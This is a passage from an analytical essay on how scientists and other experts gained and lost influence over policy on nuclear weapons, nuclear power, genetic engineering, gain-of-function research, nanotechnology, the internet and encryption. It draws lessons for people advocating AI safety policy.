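By the spring of 1945 Szilard was worried about an arms race with the Soviet Union. Einstein wrote him another introduction to Roosevelt, and Eleanor Roosevelt offered him an appointment for May, but the president died on 12 April. President Truman's staff sent Szilard instead to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes later recalled disliking Szilard's manner and his wish to help make policy.

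Other physicists had a formal role. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton formed the scientific panel of the Interim Committee on the bomb, chaired by Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, finished the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first, arguing that a surprise attack would make agreement on international control much harder to reach. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. When asked about a demonstration, the four panel members replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

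The decision therefore matched the advice of the scientists with access. It is hard to call this influence, since the committee had made its recommendation two weeks before the scientists replied. Szilard then collected 70 signatures on a petition to Truman, which the army held up until it was too late. The army was a poor channel for his petition, since General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had once wanted to imprison him as a security risk.

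The view that leverage follows control of the technology explains this episode well if control means ownership, since the army owned the bomb that the physicists built. The physicists could perhaps have bargained earlier, when the project could not succeed without them, but most of them feared Germany then and wanted the project to succeed.

### Civilian control and the failed treaty

After Hiroshima, politicians wanted to understand atomic energy, and the scientists who gained most from this often held no official position. The War Department backed a bill that would have given the military a large role in running atomic energy, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it. Younger scientists from the wartime laboratories opposed it, spoke to the press, and went to Washington to lobby Congress. Their groups became the Federation of American Scientists. They found an ally in Senator Brien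 McMahon, whose alternative bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

This was a victory for latecomers over people with established access. The younger scientists had contributed knowledge that legislators wanted and a cause that the public could follow. A power struggle within the government also helped them. According to Power Magazine, some of Truman's staff wanted the executive branch to have authority over atomic energy, while Democrats in Congress wanted more control themselves. Civilian control might therefore have won some support without the scientists. The law also gave them only part of what they wanted, since it emphasised secrecy and continued weapons production, according to a history published by the NRC, the nuclear regulator that later replaced part of the AEC.

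The physicists had less success with international control, although they came closer to writing the policy. Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who became the AEC's first chairman, led the work on an American proposal in early 1946. Oppenheimer was their most influential consultant. Under the plan, an international authority would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants, so that no country had to trust another to use them peacefully. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no great power could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

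Stalin already had a bomb programme and may well have refused any version of the plan that left the United States with bombs while inspectors entered Soviet territory, though some of the physicists blamed Baruch's changes for its failure. Oppenheimer had gained a good deal of influence over American policy, but international control also required Soviet agreement.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

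For a few years, some of the physicists had about as much access as outside advisers can get. Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, whose members included Fermi and Isidor Rabi. The commission's chief historian later thought the committee had been more influential in the early years than the commission itself.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. No member at the meeting dissented, and three of the five AEC commissioners also opposed the programme. Truman approved work on the bomb in January 1950. The physicists Edward Teller and Lawrence, who wanted to build it, had the support of Lewis Strauss, one of the other two commissioners, and of McMahon, the scientists' ally in 1946. McMahon now chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw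 the AEC for Congress. The advisers had kept their access to the AEC, but the decision had moved to the president, his cabinet and Congress, where their opponents were also well connected.

Oppenheimer's opponents later used his advice against him. Strauss, who according to Power Magazine had feuded with Lilienthal over secrecy, became chairman of the AEC in 1953 under President Eisenhower. That December the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. His accusers cited his prewar left-wing associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing that examined his 1949 advice in detail, the commission voted four to one in June 1954 against restoring his clearance.

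Oppenheimer could no longer read secret documents, so he could no longer advise on them. This was a much harsher backlash than the London adviser would face if a new minister ignored her emails. His exclusion also gave every remaining adviser a reason to be careful about what he put in writing.

### The science advisers and the test ban

The physicists as a group lost much less than Oppenheimer did. Rabi had opposed the hydrogen bomb in even stronger terms and defended Oppenheimer at the hearing, yet he kept his clearance. He also knew Eisenhower from Columbia University, where Rabi taught and Eisenhower had been president. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower met a committee of scientists chaired by Rabi, who suggested that the president needed a full-time science adviser. Eisenhower soon appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts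 Institute of Technology, to the post and moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee.

This is the best example in the nuclear history of early access becoming more valuable in a crisis. Rabi, an old acquaintance of the president, was in the room with a specific proposal when the president wanted help. He needed a general alarm about Soviet technology to create the opening, but he was better placed to use it than an equally able stranger would have been.

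The new committee soon changed the advice Eisenhower heard on nuclear testing. In June 1957 Strauss had taken Teller and Lawrence to tell him that further tests could produce bombs with very little radioactive fallout. In April 1958 Killian reported that his committee thought halting tests would benefit the United States. By August Eisenhower had offered to suspend tests while the two sides negotiated. He had changed his position within about a year, after hearing from different scientists, but he was also under pressure to respond to the Soviet Union, which had announced its own suspension in March.

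The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had favoured a complete ban, but the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how to inspect for underground explosions. Public alarm about fallout and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also pushed both leaders towards an agreement. The advisers deserve more credit for starting the talks in 1958 than for the treaty itself. Neither country has tested a bomb in the atmosphere since, though fear of fallout might eventually have ended such tests without a treaty.

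### Expert networks and the missile defence treaty

The strongest claims for long-run influence concern the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's missiles. Experts had to work out why two enemies would want such an agreement. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one builds a defence that stops half of those fired at it. The other now needs 2,000 missiles to land as many as before, and it will probably build them. It may also fear that its opponent plans to attack first, then use the defence to stop any surviving missiles fired in return.

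In a 1992 article, *The Emergence of Cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced this reasoning to American scientists and strategists of the late 1950s. He called them an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and a view of what to do about it. They developed the theory of arms control at universities and research institutes, and several of them joined Kennedy's administration in 1961. Their ideas then spread within the government and, through meetings and negotiations, to the Soviet Union. Adler argued that the network mattered because it taught policymakers to recognise a shared interest in stability.

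In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista studied the Soviet side by following contacts at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957, and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. At a Pugwash meeting in 1964, American physicists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Most of their Soviet colleagues disagreed, because defending one's own people seemed obviously good. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, still held that view when he met President Johnson in 1967. Over the following years, more Soviet scientists accepted the American argument and presented it to their leaders, who signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

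Evangelista also thought that a government's structure affects how useful access is. In the Soviet Union, very few people were worth persuading and they were hard for outsiders to reach, but a convinced leader could change policy quickly. The American system gave outsiders many more ways to reach policymakers, but changing policy then required much more agreement. Charbel-Raphael's preference for the two or three people who matter in Paris follows the same logic, although France is far more open than the Soviet Union was.

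A simpler explanation than either account is that the two governments might have agreed to stop out of self-interest anyway. Missile defences were expensive and did not work well, the US Senate had come within one vote of blocking the American system in 1969, and Soviet leaders feared losing a race against American technology. Adler would reply that neither side could see limiting defences as in its interest until someone had explained why they were dangerous. This is plausible, and Kosygin's initial reaction supports it, but a history of one treaty cannot show what would have happened without the experts. The scientists and the sight of America building its own system probably both contributed to the Soviet change of mind.

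The treaty outlasted the political access that had helped produce it. President Nixon abolished the science advisory committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. The treaty stayed in force under the next five presidents, until George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002. Staff and institutions probably helped it last, since the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress had created in 1961, operated until 1999.

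Nuclear policy has since become less restrained. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, told physicists that the number of nuclear weapons was rising again for the first time since the end of the Cold War. Still, the weapons have spread to new countries more slowly than Kennedy feared. According to Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 nations might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them.

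Szilard never regained the kind of access he had briefly had in 1939. He tried other routes, including a private meeting with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1960. In 1962, after spending much of his career trying to reach presidents, he founded the Council for a Livable World, which raised money for Senate candidates who favoured arms control. *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2015) describes the council as his legacy.

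The physicists' record supports funding a network of advisers more than any single one. Oppenheimer lost his access in an afternoon, but the government could still turn to Rabi, Killian and Wiesner. The record also suggests that funders need patience, perhaps more than AI will allow, since 26 years passed between the failed plan of 1946 and the missile treaty.

### The monopoly over nuclear power

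Civilian nuclear power is another test of the same views, with a different kind of insider. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and made the AEC responsible for both promoting the new industry and regulating its safety. According to the NRC's history of the period, the AEC gave most of its attention to promotion and to weapons. The Joint Committee had exclusive jurisdiction in Congress over atomic energy. The AEC used the committee for protection when the White House tried to change the agency's policies or budget, and Power Magazine calls their relationship "symbiotic and sycophantic".

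*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes a triangle of electric utilities, the AEC and the Joint Committee, each of which gained from supporting the others. Most of Congress was outside it. A bill described in a file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library required the Joint Committee to report annually, because many members of Congress felt poorly informed about nuclear weapons and international atomic energy.

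Baumgartner and Jones developed their account of policy monopolies mainly from the case of nuclear power. They begin with the optimism of 1955, when Americans expected electricity "too cheap to meter", and say that two decades later the public was just as firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous. To date the change, they classified articles listed in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines, by whether their subject was favourable or unfavourable to the industry. They also coded congressional hearings by tone and recorded which committee held each one.

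Magazine coverage of nuclear power was mostly favourable in the 1950s and turned mostly critical around the end of the 1960s. Hearings then became more frequent and more hostile, and they spread from the Joint Committee to many other committees whose members had no reason to protect the industry. That order fits their theory of how monopolies break up but does not prove it, since a growing environmental movement could have caused both changes. *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* (Robinson, 2016) quotes their observation that monopolies over tobacco, pesticides, trucking and several other industries also broke up or changed radically in the mid-1970s. So many collapses at once suggest that the critics of nuclear power succeeded partly because of lucky timing.

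Their claim about public opinion is too strong. In June 1976 Californians voted about two to one against a proposal to restrict nuclear plants. Editors, judges and legislators had turned against the industry before most voters did, so insiders can lose control of an issue well before it decides elections.

### How the critics got in

Much of the early criticism came from people with inside knowledge. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, argued from 1969 that routine releases from reactors would cause cancer and genetic damage. In 1971 the AEC proposed stricter limits on releases, as *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts. The institutions then changed quickly, according to Benson's chronology.

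- In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to prepare its own environmental impact statements. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months.
- In August 1971 President Nixon made James Schlesinger, an economist, chairman of the AEC. Schlesinger helped to decide against appealing the ruling and told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its "political, social and commercial battles".
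- In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to prevent a meltdown. They lasted 18 months and produced over 20,000 pages of testimony. An alliance of sixty non-governmental groups took part, and activists accused the AEC of intimidating staff who had doubts about safety.
- In 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over safety regulation from the AEC, which Congress had abolished.
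- In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among committees less friendly to the industry. Several of its long-serving members had retired or lost their seats the year before.

Schlesinger replaced Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had signed the Franck Report in 1945 and had chaired the AEC for ten years. Seaborg's rise from ignored expert to high office fits the view that access grows, but by the time he left, critics were accusing the agency he ran of ignoring them. The Federation of American Scientists, which had grown out of the campaign for civilian control, was also complaining about the results. Its newsletter, FAS (1975), said that the AEC had never completed an experimental test of the emergency cooling system and had relied on computer models instead.

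Benson found that companies waited an average of 14 months for construction permits issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Applications already under review when the ruling came took 40 months, and later ones took 33. The average for operating licences rose from 21 months for those issued before the ruling to 46 for those under review at the time. Review times had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling was not the only cause.

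The critics mostly lost their formal arguments. Benson reports a 1979 study by Cohen, which found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections to construction permits. Yet hearings with objections about accident safety took 11.2 months longer on average. Cohen thought this was mainly because the objections drew attention to questions that the regulator's own staff could not answer. If so, the critics had influence even when they formally lost, which Dür warned can happen with lobbying in general.

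The delays may have made reactors safer. A licence review that took 10 per cent longer was associated with about 4 per cent fewer reported incidents once the reactor was running. Benson controlled for many other differences between plants but says his data cannot establish cause.

The critics' contribution to the industry's decline is harder to measure. High interest rates, lower forecasts of electricity demand and construction costs far above budget led companies to abandon many reactors. A paper from the French research institute Ifri attributes the halt in new American plants to economics as well as political obstacles. Terry Lodge, a lawyer who fought the industry, told a historian that he and his fellow activists were "gnats flying around the giant's head". But longer reviews also raised costs, so the political and economic causes are difficult to separate.

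When the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, the Joint Committee had been gone for two years and the new regulator was already in place. The accident paused licensing for just under a year. If it had happened in 1965, the AEC and the Joint Committee would have handled it. The critics' work in the early 1970s therefore determined which officials handled the crisis, although most of the critics were not officials themselves.

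The industry's supporters had also done little to protect their position. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982), the Joint Committee exercised its power largely outside legislation and made many basic decisions behind closed doors. As a result, no law committed the country to nuclear power as its main source of electricity, and none had to be repealed when the committee lost its power. The critics, by contrast, had a court ruling, an environmental statute and a separate regulator, all of which would have been difficult to undo.

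The nuclear industry did not necessarily lose the support of officials when it lost the institutions. In *Nuclear power decision makers speak* (1983), Lichter wrote that hearings had multiplied and grown more critical, but warned against concluding that decision-makers had become as wary of nuclear power as the public. An industry with sympathetic officials can keep some influence under stricter rules, though it has to exercise that influence in public.

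### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear cases began under a state monopoly. The US Atomic Energy Commission owned the weapons, the laboratories and at first all the reactor fuel, so the government could exclude an expert by revoking their security clearance. Private companies own the leading AI models, and an AI safety advocate who falls out with a ministry can still publish, brief the opposition or work for a developer. But in 1950 the American government already controlled the hydrogen bomb work it was being asked to forgo, whereas a government that accepts advice about an AI model may first have to impose it on a company.

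Secrecy also affected who could take part. Before August 1945 the dissenting scientists could not appeal to the public without committing a crime, so private access was their only legal route. The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949 was also largely secret. AI companies keep many details to themselves, but people have argued publicly about AI's dangers for years. Early private access is therefore less necessary for AI than it was for the bomb, and officials have more advisers to choose from.

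The physicists also had an unusually strong claim to be heard. They knew from the start that a working bomb would be extraordinarily destructive, and after Hiroshima nobody disputed it. Their arguments with politicians were about what to do. AI experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what would cause it, so an official can reject one expert's advice by citing another. The closest modern equivalents of Oppenheimer and Rabi are probably senior researchers at the frontier developers, who have built the systems they warn about. The London adviser has more in common with the groups that attended the reactor hearings, and those groups needed a legal right to attend above all.

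## Genetic engineering, virus research, nanotechnology and the internet

The American government owned nuclear technology from the start. It also paid for much of the early work on genetic engineering, dangerous viruses, nanotechnology and the internet, but left most of that work to universities and companies, so these cases are closer to AI than nuclear technology is. Three questions apply to each: who had access before people became alarmed, what happened when they did, and what remained ten or more years later.

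### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists developed recombinant DNA, a technique for joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. The technique had not yet harmed anyone, and some scientists thought the request excessive, but Vermeer reports that academic and industrial laboratories all complied.

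In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to lift the pause. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and officials also came. They agreed to resume the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned their conclusions into guidelines. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria, and NIH ruled out a few kinds altogether.

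Biologists had nearly all the access at this stage. They had raised the alarm themselves, and they dominated the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had created in 1974. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a spring 2025 essay in The New Atlantis, repeats an old complaint that experts at Asilomar limited public participation and wrote their own rules to avoid burdensome government rules.

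Other people became alarmed in 1976, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some experiments at its universities. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. The NIH guidelines applied only to institutions that took federal money, and several bills would have extended similar rules to companies. Biologists lobbied against the stricter versions, and they had new evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic. Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in 1977, and none of the bills passed.

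Genetic engineering is an exception to Culpepper's finding that insiders lose power when an issue becomes prominent. The biologists could show that the danger was smaller than they had first suggested, and no accident proved them wrong.

Much of what they built lasted. NIH loosened the guidelines starting in 1978 but kept the advisory committee, which later reviewed proposals for human gene therapy. NIH didn't give the committee a new name and a different job until 2019, 45 years after creating it. In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided genetically engineered products among three existing agencies and relied mainly on existing laws. Later administrations updated the framework, but it was still the basis of American biotechnology policy in the 2020s.

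It is hard to say how much of this depended on Asilomar. Without the conference, Congress might have passed a law in 1977, or it might have taken no interest, since the scientists themselves had publicized the danger.

Katja Grace, who studied Szilard for MIRI, also wrote a case study of Asilomar in 2015 to check the popular story that scientists foresaw the dangers of a new technology and acted in advance. She concluded that the dangers that prompted the conference were relatively immediate. Laboratories could already do the experiments that worried Berg's committee. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a profession can act quickly on a risk it is about to create, but not much evidence about the value of preparing decades ahead.

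Berg's success was also hard to repeat. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, and the following year Berg and other researchers called for a worldwide moratorium on such work. This time many leading scientists disagreed in public, and neither the national academies nor the World Health Organization strictly recommended a moratorium. Vermeer attributes the difference partly to more people having a stake in the outcome and partly to ethical disagreements, which are harder to settle than questions about laboratory safety.

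### Virus research before the pandemic

In this debate, gain-of-function research means experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between mammals. Its defenders say it shows which viruses to prepare for. In 2011 scientists learned that two teams with NIH funding had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. About half the people known to have caught H5N1 had died of it.

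The government had created a panel of outside experts for such questions in 2004, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board at first recommended unanimously that the teams publish their results without the exact mutations. Early in 2012 officials called its members to a meeting to reconsider. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for the research, were among those who argued there for full publication. The board changed its advice, and both papers appeared. Much as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with reactors, NIH was both promoting the work and helping to decide how much scrutiny it needed.

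In July 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, helped bring together about 20 critics of the research. Nicholas Evans, who had just finished his doctorate, drafted their two-paragraph statement while staying at Lipsitch's house. It asked for an assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed it, and hundreds signed a rival statement defending existing safety standards.

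The critics were lucky with their timing. That summer, news broke that a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of employees to anthrax, that an unsecured NIH storage room had contained vials of smallpox virus, and that another laboratory had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. Reporters phoned during the critics' meeting. A few months later, the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and two kinds of coronavirus.

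None of the accidents involved gain-of-function work, so the critics were attaching their proposal to somebody else's problem, which is a good example of Kingdon's coupling. The critics had been making their case for only a couple of years. Meanwhile, as the accidents became public, the longest-serving members of the biosecurity board received emails dismissing them.

The pause did not cover an NIH-funded project on coronaviruses that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, yet it delayed some influenza studies that officials later judged to be low-risk. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced the pause with a system in which funding agencies such as NIH chose which proposals to refer to a health department committee for review. The New Atlantis essay describes three early cases. Two projects resumed, and the committee approved a third with changes, though that project's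 funding went to other methods.

The committee could also be slow. One team applied for a grant in February 2022 to study mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19. The committee rejected the proposal 29 months later, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

### Soares's test

In early 2021 Nate Soares was advising people in his circle to do all they could to improve government policy on biological risk, because he regarded it as a practice run for AI. A pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. By his account, only about half a dozen scientists were enthusiastic about gain-of-function research, whereas AI had enormous economic interests behind it. He argued that if advocates could not get gain-of-function research banned in those conditions, they should not expect governments to cooperate on the harder problem of AI.

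By 2022 he thought the advocates had achieved almost nothing. The American government was still funding risky experiments and had put little money into work that might prevent a pandemic. One reader cited President Biden's main spending bill, which originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness before Congress dropped the money. The reader thought supporters had enough connections to get the proposal onto the agenda but too little power to protect it from competing demands. In that case, their access and some early influence did not last until the final vote.

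A British reader had the opposite experience during the pandemic, and came to think that influencing policy was easy and that too few people were trying. The reader also noted that nobody in the discussion had listed the campaigns that had supposedly failed. Both accounts are personal impressions, and both could be accurate, since a few advisers can probably reach a larger share of the relevant officials in London than in Washington. Another reader said that activists in other fields expect a major reform to take six to ten years, which would make 2022 too early to judge.

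Soares's critics also doubted that one case could support such a broad conclusion. Governments had prepared well for the Year 2000 computer bug, for instance, and had helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. A defender of Soares replied that AI would require governments to do better than they ever had, so past successes with easier problems gave little reason for optimism.

American policy changed after this exchange. In May 2024 the Biden administration published rules that would subject more kinds of experiment to outside review. They were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research".

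The replacement came almost 11 months late, in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment where the consequences for society could be serious. They include making a pathogen spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. A single independent body will review borderline proposals. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work may lose federal research money for up to five years. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules covered a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones depend on what an experiment might lead to.

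So the result of Soares's test is different in 2026 than it was in 2022, because a government has now restricted the research. The ban applies in one country and only to federal money, far short of the global ban he had in mind, and it came more than six years after the pandemic began. If restrictions on AI took that long to follow a serious incident, companies would have released many more generations of models in the meantime.

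### Whether early advocates caused the ban

Trump issued his order before it was clear how Biden's rules would work, which suggests that the change of government mattered most. His health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and his NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had both said that gain-of-function research created the COVID-19 virus.

Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, observes that most of the ban's seven categories appeared in the Fink Report, a 2004 expert study. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for strict regulation. DiEuliis and Giordano (2022), in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*, had recommended closer vetting of foreign laboratories that receive American money, which the new policy also requires. These precedents support the idea that early definitions can last. But the overlap with the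 Fink Report does not prove that officials took the categories from it, because any list of ways to make a virus more dangerous would share much with that report.

Biden's rules show that policy was already getting stricter before the election. If Trump had lost, virologists would probably have faced more reviews but no ban. The early advocates can reasonably claim some credit for the reviews, but the pandemic and the election contributed more to the ban than they did.

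Some of those advocates opposed or had concerns about the measures that followed. In 2024, 14 of the 15 members of a Senate committee supported a bill to create an independent board that could veto risky research, and the committee approved it. Evans, who had drafted the critics' statement ten years earlier, thought his side should join the virologists in opposing the bill. Lipsitch has long argued for tighter rules, but Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports his concern that the 2026 policy could be either too loose or too strict in practice.

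Newer and blunter campaigners had gained more influence than they had. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers biologist who co-founded Biosafety Now in 2023, complained that insiders had spent years making policies intended not to hinder research. He said Senator Rand Paul's office had consulted him on the Senate bill. In 2025 he became a contractor advising NIH on the new restrictions.

His access did not last either. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that NIH let him go in August 2025, along with another adviser, Edward Hammond. Hammond said the White House had requested his dismissal. Nickels thought that with the two of them gone, nobody was arguing for protecting the public rather than scientists. The ban still came 11 months later, which suggests it did not depend on either of them.

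### How the virologists lost

The New Atlantis essay argues that virologists, the insiders in this debate, brought much of their defeat on themselves. For years they discussed risks and benefits in journals and government committees, and most Americans had never heard of gain-of-function research until the pandemic. The essay maintains that how much risk to accept is a moral and political question, which experts can inform but cannot settle. If scientists had argued about it in public and accepted compromises, they might have obtained a policy that lasted.

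This account of how quiet influence can fail is convincing, but the proposed remedy is less certain. A public debate in 2012 might have brought a ban sooner, since the experiments sound alarming and their benefits are hard to explain. After 2021, opinions about the origin of COVID-19 followed party lines, and a lecture on vaccine research would have persuaded few people who blamed virologists for the pandemic.

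The virologists also kept some influence over how the government carried out Trump's order. In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects under it. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu, and very few involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist and longtime critic of the research, told Britschgi that NIH staff responsible for virology had "simply nullified the executive order" by leaving out obvious cases. NIH said it strongly supported the order, and confusion over a new definition could also explain the strange choice of projects. But Jeffery Taubenberger, the new head of the institute that funds most of this research, had long defended it. Insiders who lose a public argument may still help carry out the resulting policy.

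Trump's ban could be short-lived because it rests on an executive order rather than a law. Evans told Undark that the Biden policy, which had the same weakness, was "like smoke" compared with a law. Funding agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the government accepts that stopping privately funded work would require legislation.

### Nanotechnology

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, had excellent early access to policymakers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control, a danger that became known as "grey goo". In June 1992 he testified about molecular nanotechnology to a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore, who became vice-president seven months later.

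Drexler's case suggests that access does not always grow as officials are promoted. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research programme, but it mostly funded chemistry, materials science and electronics at very small scales. The scientists who ran it had little interest in Drexler's machines.

The same year, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a widely read essay in *Wired* magazine. He drew on Drexler's warnings to argue that humanity should give up some lines of research. This put the initiative's supporters in a difficult position, since they were asking Congress to fund a field that its best-known writer had said might destroy the world.

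The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who had lobbied for the initiative, argued that Drexler's machines could never work because their "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers. Late in 2003 the two men published a last, bitter exchange, in which Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children. That December President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The law set aside no money for Drexler's programme. Its supporters had hoped for a serious study of molecular manufacturing, but the law required only a one-off study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible.

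The initiative was still running 20 years later, and the word "nanotechnology", which Drexler had made popular, stayed in use with a different meaning. He may have helped create the interest that led to the initiative, although chemists and electronics companies had their own reasons to want it.

Smalley's objections could also have been right, in which case officials left Drexler out because his ideas were wrong. Nobody has yet built the kind of machine Drexler described. But officials had to choose between the two experts before the question was settled, and Smalley had a laboratory, a Nobel Prize and a reassuring message. An AI safety advocate whose warnings conflict with a government's growth plans could face the same difficulty, though AI systems already exist and people can test them.

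### The internet

Engineers and officials worked closely together on the early internet, and few people outside computing paid attention. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation funded the work. The engineers decided how the network would operate, circulating proposals in open documents called Requests for Comments. In 1995 the foundation handed over its main network to private companies.

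The first widespread public alarm was about pornography. In February 1996 Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down most of that ban in June 1997, but another part of the act, Section 230, survived. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden had written it after a New York court held that an online service could be liable for a customer's post because it moderated its message boards. Under Section 230, such services are generally not liable for what their users post and are protected when they remove offensive material.

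So the same wave of alarm produced a restriction that lasted less than 17 months and a protection for companies, Section 230, that has lasted for decades. Search engines and social networks grew under Section 230 and then had a strong reason to defend it. Congress narrowed it in 2018 to allow some cases about sex trafficking, and politicians in both parties have often called for its repeal. Its counterfactual persistence is probably high, because it seems unlikely that Congress would have passed so broad a protection for the first time in 2018, when many legislators were angry with social media companies.

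In July 1997 the Clinton administration published a *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. It urged governments to avoid unnecessary restrictions and new taxes. The framework had no legal force, but it guided American policy for years, partly because the companies it favoured grew rich and partly because anyone who later proposed regulation had to overcome the habit of leaving the internet alone.

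Vermeer considers the early internet close to a best case for private governance, but he also uses it to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, which is that by the time a technology's harm is clear, changing its design is expensive. Callander's worry about AI is a narrower version of this dilemma. The engineers who had early control of the internet also kept some independence from the government that had funded them. Their main standards body once refused an American request to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully intercept messages, saying this would harm security and privacy.

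### Encryption

In the early 1970s, governments were almost the only users of strong encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was part of the government and so had as much political access as anyone could want. Publicly funded academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. In this case, the first to become alarmed were insiders at the NSA, who feared that foreign governments would adopt the method.

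The agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research. It then warned the organisers of a conference that their event would violate arms-export rules. When the press accused it of harassing scientists, Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began discussing its concerns with universities instead. They agreed that some research needed a security review and that the reviews should have limits.

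Vermeer thinks this agreement broke down partly because officials did not keep talking to people outside government. Over the next two decades, banks, hospitals and online shops came to need strong encryption, while the government still classed it as a munition and restricted its export. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials decrypt them with keys held by two government agencies. Companies and civil liberties groups opposed it, a researcher found a flaw in it the following year, and hardly anyone bought it.

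In 1996 a report from the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Court cases about free speech weakened the export rules further, and in January 2000 the government removed most of them. The NSA kept its access to officials throughout, but it lost the argument because it no longer controlled the technology and the companies that now depended on encryption had money and public sympathy.

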